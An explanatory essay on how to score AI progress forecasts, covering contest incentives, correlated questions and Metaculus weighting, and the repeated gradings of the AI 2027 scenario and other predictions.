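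Gambling can improve a forecaster's chance of winning even when the outcomes don't share a cause. In an example from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), Alice correctly gives an event a 50% chance, while Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%, so one of them always beats her. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes two forecasters who believe an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. The paper proves that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice unless it picks the winner partly by chance.

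The usual remedy is to ask more questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest with five numerical questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% after distorting one forecast and 17.3% after distorting two. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

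In their simulation, however, the questions were independent. When questions share one cause, adding more of them doesn't remove the temptation and may strengthen it. If Max says 90%, he beats Ines 50% of the time whether there is one question or twenty, but a win over twenty questions looks much more like skill.

People can also win this way without meaning to gamble. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many less accurate ones happened to err towards the outcomes. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made large errors, which is probably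 more realistic for AI.

Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but acknowledged that real contestants see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. If most people in an AI contest underestimate a year's progress, the few who expected a great deal will take the top places. Some may have had good reasons and others may have gambled like Max, but their scores won't show which.

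### When nobody is left to keep score

Suppose a question asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030. If it does, nobody will compute the scores. A forecaster who believes the probability is c but states q can therefore expect a Brier score only in the other case, and the expected penalty is:

> (1 − c)q²

The penalty is lowest when the forecast probability, q, is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and says so will score slightly worse than someone who says 0% in every future where anyone can check. No proper scoring rule avoids this, because every such rule has to score both outcomes.

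The missing outcomes can also distort scores on ordinary questions about progress. Suppose that fast and slow years in the example are equally likely, but one in five fast years ends in a catastrophe that destroys the records. Slow years will then outnumber fast ones by five to four in the surviving records, so Ruth will beat Max there more often than he beats her. People who study only those records would conclude that optimism about the speed of AI was a mistake.

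Long delays can have a similar effect without any catastrophe. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company. A yes would bring a lot of points, while a no would probably take five years to resolve, by which time the forecaster wouldn't care about the score. This encourages forecasts that are too high.

The same bias affects leaderboards while a contest is still running. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After a year, about two have resolved yes and none can have resolved no. Someone who said 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who correctly said 20% has 0.64. After ten years, their scores should be about 0.25 and 0.16. Metaculus's solution is to leave each question out of the scores until its scheduled date,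 even if the event happens early. This corrects the bias caused by delays, but not the bias in questions about extinction.

### Giving related questions less weight

In 2024 Metaculus proposed counting related questions for less when it compares forecasters. One example was a set of questions about which of fifteen countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the virus spread, many would resolve yes, and if it didn't, most would resolve no. For a group of N logically related questions, each one gets a weight of:

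> log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Each question in a group of three has a weight of 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of 64 counts as about six.

In the example with Ines and Max, the formula gives each of the twenty questions a weight of 0.21, for a total of 4.2. That is much better than counting them as twenty, but it is nearly three times the true effective number of 1.5. The formula is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.2 in a group of twenty. The total also keeps rising as the group grows, whereas the effective number never exceeds 1/r. Metaculus designed the formula for groups such as "Will X be greater than 1?" and "Will X be greater than 2?", so it may not suit questions that merely share a cause.

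The weights can change rankings a good deal. In a contest for AI forecasters, one bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms rose from 13th place to 6th with the weights. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus also calculated margins of error from the weighted number of questions, which made them wider. It admits that the method doesn't capture all the correlations and that choosing weights is often subjective.

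Weighting the questions can't stop Max if they all have the same cause, because his average is still 0.09 or 0.73. Weighting is more useful if the contest also includes, say, twenty independent questions on other subjects. It would then reduce the AI questions' share of the total score from half to 17%, so a lucky guess about the pace of AI would matter less.

### Changing the prize

A contest can also award its prizes by lottery. Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving people more tickets for better scores, to give them a reason to improve their expected score instead of their chance of coming first. Suppose that Ines and Max get one ticket for every 0.01 by which their Brier score is below 1. Ines gets 75 tickets in any year, while Max gets 91 in a fast year and 27 in a slow one. Her chance of winning is 45% in a fast year and 74% in a slow one, or 59% overall, compared with about 50% if the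 best score wins.

It is hard to decide how steeply to reward accuracy. Someone who enters 50% on every question without doing any research also gets 75 tickets, but if better scores earn many more tickets, gambling becomes attractive again. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) aims more modestly for a contest where every sensible strategy keeps forecasts within a fixed distance of people's beliefs.

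Whoever comes first can gain fame as well as money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but few people would enter a contest for prestige if nobody could learn that they had won. A small team that doesn't rank its members avoids most of these problems.

### Conditional forecasts

Ines's single figure of 50% leaves out most of what she knows. She could instead record a 50% chance of fast progress, and forecast 90% on each question if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Whichever happens, one set of twenty conditional forecasts counts and the other is void. The set that counts has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and her calibration chart should look about right. If Max uses the same conditional forecasts but gives fast progress a 90% chance, his gamble affects only one of his 21 scored forecasts.

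Forecasts that are conditional on the pace of AI progress need a condition that someone can check, such as whether the largest AI companies double their spending on computing. If the condition captures the pace only loosely, the remaining questions will still be correlated. The forecasts for the pace that doesn't occur also go untested, so results from a fast year don't show how well Ines understands slow ones.

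A conditional forecast doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. Spending might double because AI is already improving quickly, in which case forcing companies to spend more might do little to speed it up. This doesn't affect scoring, but it matters to anyone using the forecast to choose a policy.

AI tools may not help much with conditional forecasts yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there also said that an AI told to assume fast progress just raises all its estimates about AI, without working out what would follow.

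### Separate periods and better questions

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each. Varying only the questions' resolution dates isn't enough, because one early guess could still decide all the results. If fast and slow years occur independently, Max has a 25% chance of beating Ines two years in a row. Over ten years, his chance of a better average than hers is about 6%.

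Few people want to wait ten years, but questions that resolve one after another within a year can also help. If Ines sees the first question resolve yes, she can raise her next forecast to 82%. If she makes full use of each result, her later errors won't be correlated with her earlier ones. A team that updates its forecasts every quarter gets some of this benefit if it keeps and scores each version.

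The choice of questions probably matters most. After a few questions about the overall pace of AI, more will add little, so the rest should cover other things. Some could compare two measures, for example whether the best score will rise more on FrontierMath or on OSWorld. Fast progress would tend to raise both, so the answer depends more on which skills improve than on the overall pace. Another could be whether AI companies' revenue will grow faster than it did the year before while benchmark gains slow down, which would have tested something that most respondents missed in 2025.

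When people disagree, as they do over whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, the best questions are those on which the two sides expect different answers. Epoch AI suggests testing whether models have one deep ability by checking whether those that are good at everything else also do well on an unusual benchmark. But outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

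The team of six with fifteen questions probably needs only three about the overall pace of progress. The other twelve could include comparisons between benchmarks, some conditional forecasts, and questions about laws, jobs and public opinion. Before settling on the list, each member can pick a few pairs of questions and write down how much a yes on one would change their forecast for the other. If most of these changes are large, the list is too narrow.

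## Grading a single scenario

A scenario may contain dozens of dated claims about AI, but unlike a team's recorded forecasts, they come without probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. The claims also depend on each other, because each event in the story helps cause the next. People still want to know whether a scenario is coming true, and they have graded *AI 2027* many times since 2025.

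### The most likely story is still unlikely

Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80% likely. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The author should expect two steps to fail, so a critic who finds two failures hasn't shown that the author's probabilities were wrong. If the steps all depended on one cause and always happened together, the chance would be 80%. Real scenarios fall between these two cases. Adding a detail cannot make a scenario more likely, even if it makes it easier to believe.

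*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents are clumsy in 2025, automate coding by early 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing, so at most one can come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the story as their best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures".

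Many readers took the title as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. A note added to the website in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario, had already mentioned a later date in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", because Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by then.

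The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 22% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 39% later. The most likely single year is 2027, but the event is three times as likely to come after 2027 as during it, and the median is in early 2029. *AI 2027* was at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, according to one of its authors, who was commenting on a sceptic's list of predictions, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). This means the author had thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario.

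Writing a scenario one period at a time can also make it too fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs this way, from the first period to the last, then scrapped the draft and started again. Suppose a story has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the likelier length for each stage gets a story that lasts 20 months, but there is only an 8% chance that all five stages will be short. The most likely total is 36 months, with two long stages and three short ones, which has a 35% chance.

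### The first official grading

In February 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. The method has four steps:

1. Describe in detail how the future will probably go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following that path. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the rest of the forecast faster or slower to match.

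The third step produces a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means a quantity moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, about six months after publication, so the multiplier is roughly 2/6, or 0.33. Over such short periods, a few weeks make a large difference. If the story's June valuation dates from the end of the month, the multiplier is nearer 0.5.

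For benchmarks, one can compare predicted and actual gains instead of dates. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the multiplier is 2.5/13, or about 0.19. Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 also predicted too high a score on this benchmark. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

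Taking all the numerical predictions together, AI Futures Project concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This stage begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the stage would begin around December 2027. The same calculation puts its end in mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

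A pace of 65% is close to what an author with a later median should have expected, so it is not necessarily a failure. Someone whose median for the start of this stage was January 2028, a year after the date in the story, was in effect predicting a pace of 21/33, or 64%.

### How the grader's choices change the result

The group got its figure of 65% by averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had an average multiplier of exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53.

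AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures, reasoning that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and that people can observe capabilities directly. This seems right. Seven predictions about computing power are also closely related, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent tests. But the choice shifts the timeline by 11 months. The stage that begins in January 2027 in the scenario would begin in April 2028 at 58% of the scenario's pace, and in May 2027 at 84%.

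The choice of which path to compare against matters just as much for METR's time horizons. At 80% reliability, the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the group's published graph, because that graph contained an error. The first comparison is a better test of the model, but someone grading a published forecast should use the second, which tests what readers were told. Otherwise, forecasters could repair their predictions after seeing the results.

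A pace multiplier can mislead if the scenario's starting point was wrong. In early 2025, AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI developers' software research. It later lowered that estimate, partly because a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. By the end of the year, it thought the speedup had grown, but only to about the level at which the scenario began. The low multiplier therefore reflected the mistake about early 2025 more than slow progress afterwards.

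Other people tend to leave out these qualifications when they report the result. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that "progress toward AGI" had reached roughly two-thirds of the expected pace. The group had measured indicators such as revenue, benchmark scores and computing power, and nobody knows how far these are from AGI. The article also did not mention that another way of averaging the same results gave 84%.

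### Later gradings and changing dates

The group's forecasts moved considerably in both directions over the year. AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, *AI Futures Model*, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. After that, the forecast dates began to move earlier. The table gives two authors' medians for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

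| Date of update | Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 65% | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | No new grading | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to new time-horizon results and the rapid spread of coding agents, and less to the grading of the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated in 2028, earlier than either author had been predicting.

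Without a grading of the same predictions at both dates, it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% came from faster AI progress and how much from the change in which predictions were graded. The August grading left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, where it had done fairly well.

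In August, AI Futures Project reported two clear misses. The scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power, which apparently hadn't happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey used to measure this showed no progress, although the group thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure.

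Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which implied that coding would be automated in mid-2027. In response, he moved his own forecast one month earlier. That is a surprisingly small change after two gradings of the scenario, but he was already relying on three other methods that gave similar dates, so he learned little from the grading.

In November the forecasts changed again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.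 In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their own forecasting model had done worse than the old story on this point. In August, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Readers can judge how far off that forecast was only because it included a probability. METR's estimate is uncertain, though. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a rate near the bottom of that range could erase the five-month lead.

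In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had predicted. Both findings could be true, because the first concerns the pace of progress at Anthropic and the second concerns the length of tasks at OpenAI. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had published less of it.

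These results also cast doubt on the fourth step of the group's method, which applies one multiplier to the rest of the story and so assumes that all later events will be delayed in the same proportion. If AI speeds up AI research, events could run at two-thirds of the predicted pace for a year and then overtake the scenario. Zvi, however, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

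### What outside graders found

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. It described this as one month behind, "weeks, not months". But these events took only about four months in the story and five in reality, so progress was at 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a stage planned for January 2027 would begin about five months late. The post acknowledges that the August predictions were the easiest to verify.

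A more systematic attempt, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), breaks the scenario into 53 predictions. Each has its own page, which lists the original claim, the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

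Of the 53 predictions, 27 (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track, though only 26% are confirmed. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises the 51% to 61%, and also leaving out the 13 "emerging" ones, because they have no firm verdict, raises it to 87%. All four figures are accurate, so anyone quoting one should say which predictions it covers.

The tracker's author sees risks arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. In the scenario, a fictional model does something similar in early 2027, about a year later. Finding security flaws is itself a capability, though, so it may be more accurate to say that AI became good at hacking sooner than in the scenario and good at some other things later.

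The tracker uses AI Futures Project's verdicts as one of its reference points, so it isn't fully independent of the official grading. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

People have graded other long predictions in the same way. "Situational Awareness", an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A scorecard at the two-year mark rated three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Three of the four predictions that had a verdict were therefore on track. Those three concerned model abilities, the growth of computing power and algorithms, and investment. The two open predictions, on AGI by 2027 and a formal US government AI project, matter more to the essay's argument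 than those three.

The one prediction marked wrong was that open-source models would fade, leaving American companies with a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. A reader objected that the leading models were still proprietary, so the prediction was at most a partial miss. The grader kept the verdict but had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse it. Setting such a rule stops the grader from quietly changing the standard, though the verdict could still be wrong.

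### Easy hits and generous readings

A count of hits rewards predictions that were never in doubt. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), one person jokingly gave themselves an A+ for predicting that the sun would rise, but similar predictions appear in serious lists. The scenario said OpenBrain had a document setting out the goals and rules for its models. AI Futures Project noted that this was already true of real companies when the scenario came out and called it an easy prediction. Under a log score, a forecaster who gives 99% to something that everyone else also expects gains almost nothing, but a count of hits gives that prediction as much credit as a correct one that few people expected.

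Graders can also count a miss as a hit by reading a prediction loosely. The person who made the sunrise prediction had also forecast that someone from the rationalist or effective altruism communities would commit a serious crime to stop an AI company's progress. They gave themselves an A because members of a fringe group had been linked to several killings. The grade dropped to D+ after commenters pointed out that the victims had no connection with AI and that the motives seemed to be money and escaping arrest.

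The official grading of *AI 2027* contains milder cases. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat services such as Slack. AI Futures Project found no especially heavy use of this kind but judged the prediction right in spirit, because agents were working more independently. That judgment is reasonable if the chat service was only an illustration, but it would have been more convincing if the scenario had specified beforehand which details mattered.

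The scenario also put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026. An early version of the August grading, preserved in a copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), measured the gap at about four months and called the prediction "basically right". The later version gives seven months and the same verdict. Both numbers are fairly close to six, so the verdict may well be fair, but nobody had said how far off the figure could be and still count as right.

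### Graders with something to gain

A scenario's authors usually know it best, but they also benefit from a good grade. AI Futures Project did report embarrassing results, including the faulty graph and slow progress on SWE-bench, and it chose the averaging method that gave the lower pace. Still, several of its measures depend on its own estimates. Nobody outside the companies can directly observe how much AI speeds up their research, so the authors have to judge both what they meant and what happened.

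Outsiders have motives too. The tracker's author hopes to create urgency about AI safety, and other graders may want to show that fears about AI are exaggerated. A good safeguard is to have two people grade the same list separately, one who expects the scenario to do well and one who expects it to do badly. They will probably disagree mostly about a few vague predictions, which a third person can settle or declare void.

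### When the early steps are right and the ending is wrong

*AI 2027* is best known for its claims about what happens after AI can do its own research, including whether such AIs share their makers' goals and whether humans stay in control. Correct predictions about agents and revenue in 2025 are only indirect evidence about those claims.

A forecast's conclusion can be far off even when most of its steps are sound. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she correctly anticipated that more computing power would drive progress and was close on spending and prices. But her central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

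The biggest error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the true figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, a 30% rate makes each unit of computing power 3.7 times as useful, while a 200% rate makes it 243 times as useful. Someone who had graded the report on data centres and chip prices would have found it on track and missed its biggest error. People who grade a scenario mainly on computing power and revenue could miss a major error in the same way.

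### What the other side expected

Even a prediction that is specific, surprising to the public and clearly correct may tell us little about who is right. It depends on how likely the event was according to the rival view. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

> new odds = old odds × (probability on the first view / probability on the second view)

Suppose someone thinks a fast view and a slow view of AI are equally likely to be right. An event in 2026 has a 60% chance of happening under the fast view and a 30% chance under the slow view. If it happens, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the fast view, so that view's probability rises from 50% to 67%. If the event had a 50% chance under the slow view, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1, and the fast view's probability would rise to 55%. If the event were equally likely under both views, the odds would not change, even if the prediction looked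 impressive.

Three such events would move the odds to 8 to 1 if they were independent under each view, but the odds might stay close to 2 to 1 if all three followed from one year of fast AI progress.

*AI 2027* and its critics shared many expectations. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that AI won't outperform most researchers or programmers by the end of that year, and that the scenario is wrong to expect a studio to make a 2025-quality video game in a month by July 2027. In a comment on those predictions, one of the scenario's authors agreed with most of them as a median expectation. The two disagreed about whether AI would be able to write new and funny jokes. Both expected that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, so its solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 count against both.

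Early results can still help distinguish between some views. Todd found that most forecasters expected less progress than occurred, so the scenario's fairly accurate picture of 2025 and 2026 is evidence against the view that AI would stall. It is much weaker evidence against the view that coding would progress rapidly but automating research will take another decade.

### The case for writing scenarios anyway

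Kokotajlo and colleagues called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still thought it was worth trying, for the same reason the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. Writing a complete story makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and may change their minds about what is likely. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out such events, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

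A list of separate forecasts can be inconsistent without anyone noticing. For example, one person could predict that AI will do most programming by 2027, that AI companies' revenue will barely grow, and that governments will pay no attention. Each forecast may look plausible alone, but anyone who tried to write a scenario in which all three happen would soon have to explain why such useful software brings in so little new revenue.

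Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted AI systems that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten lists several of its errors. The scenario predicted the export controls for 2024 and AI's first win over humans at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't occur. The success is some reason to take his next scenario seriously, although people are more likely to remember the one old scenario that did well than the many that didn't.

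Their last argument is that concrete predictions and public disagreement let people work out years later who was right. They offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. The aim is good, but comparing two stories without probabilities doesn't achieve it. If each story gets half its details right, the result depends on which details the judge considers important.

### Adding probabilities and a rival

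The fix is to keep the story and attach probabilities to its main turning points. A Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, did this for five of the scenario's claims. At one point its traders gave a 70% chance that the leading company's yearly revenue would reach $45 billion, and 62% that the mainstream view of AI would shift. They gave 48% that AI would be able to do everything in a computer science degree, 28% that there would be a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025, and 9% that the Chinese government would take over the country's AI research.

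At those prices, a reader should expect about two of the five to come true. The chance of all five would be about 0.5% if they were independent, and it can't exceed 9% however they are related. The traders were most doubtful about the Chinese takeover, and the "China Wakes Up" section was one of the scenario's clearest misses.

Authors can do the same for their own dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a full probability distribution for when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland's has a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Interpolating between these points gives about a 17% chance by November 2027, whereas Kokotajlo gave 50%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should favour Kokotajlo by about three to one if the Automated Coder arrives by then, and Lifland by five to three if it doesn't. Both have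 since changed their forecasts, but the August versions remain on record.

It is hard to decide whether a company "would rather" lose its programmers than its AI, because that means judging what it would do in a situation that may never occur. The forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so people would have to agree on whether a pause in AI development had voided them.

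A forecaster can do the same with other people's vague predictions. Anthropic had predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a claim that could prove false, described what would have to happen along the way, and gave the claim a probability of about 6%. It also says that intermediate predictions from Anthropic itself would have been welcome.

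Suppose two authors write rival stories about AI up to 2030, one fast and one slow. They agree on three turning points, and both authors give a probability for each one, assuming the previous one has happened.

| Turning point | Fast story | Slow story |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents start more than half of GitHub's pull requests in September 2027 | 90% | 80% |
| If so, a leading AI company reports by the end of 2028 that AI completes most of its research projects without human direction | 60% | 20% |
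| If so, more than half of the LEAP panel agrees by the end of 2030 that AGI exists | 50% | 10% |

The first author gives the whole path a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5), so even they think at least one step probably won't happen. The second author gives it 1.6%. The first event would favour the fast story by only nine to eight, though newspapers might report it as a sign that the story is coming true. The second event would favour the fast story by a further three to one. If AI agents pass the halfway mark on GitHub but no company reports automated research by the end of 2028, the evidence favours the slow story by about 1.8 to 1, and the third question is void.
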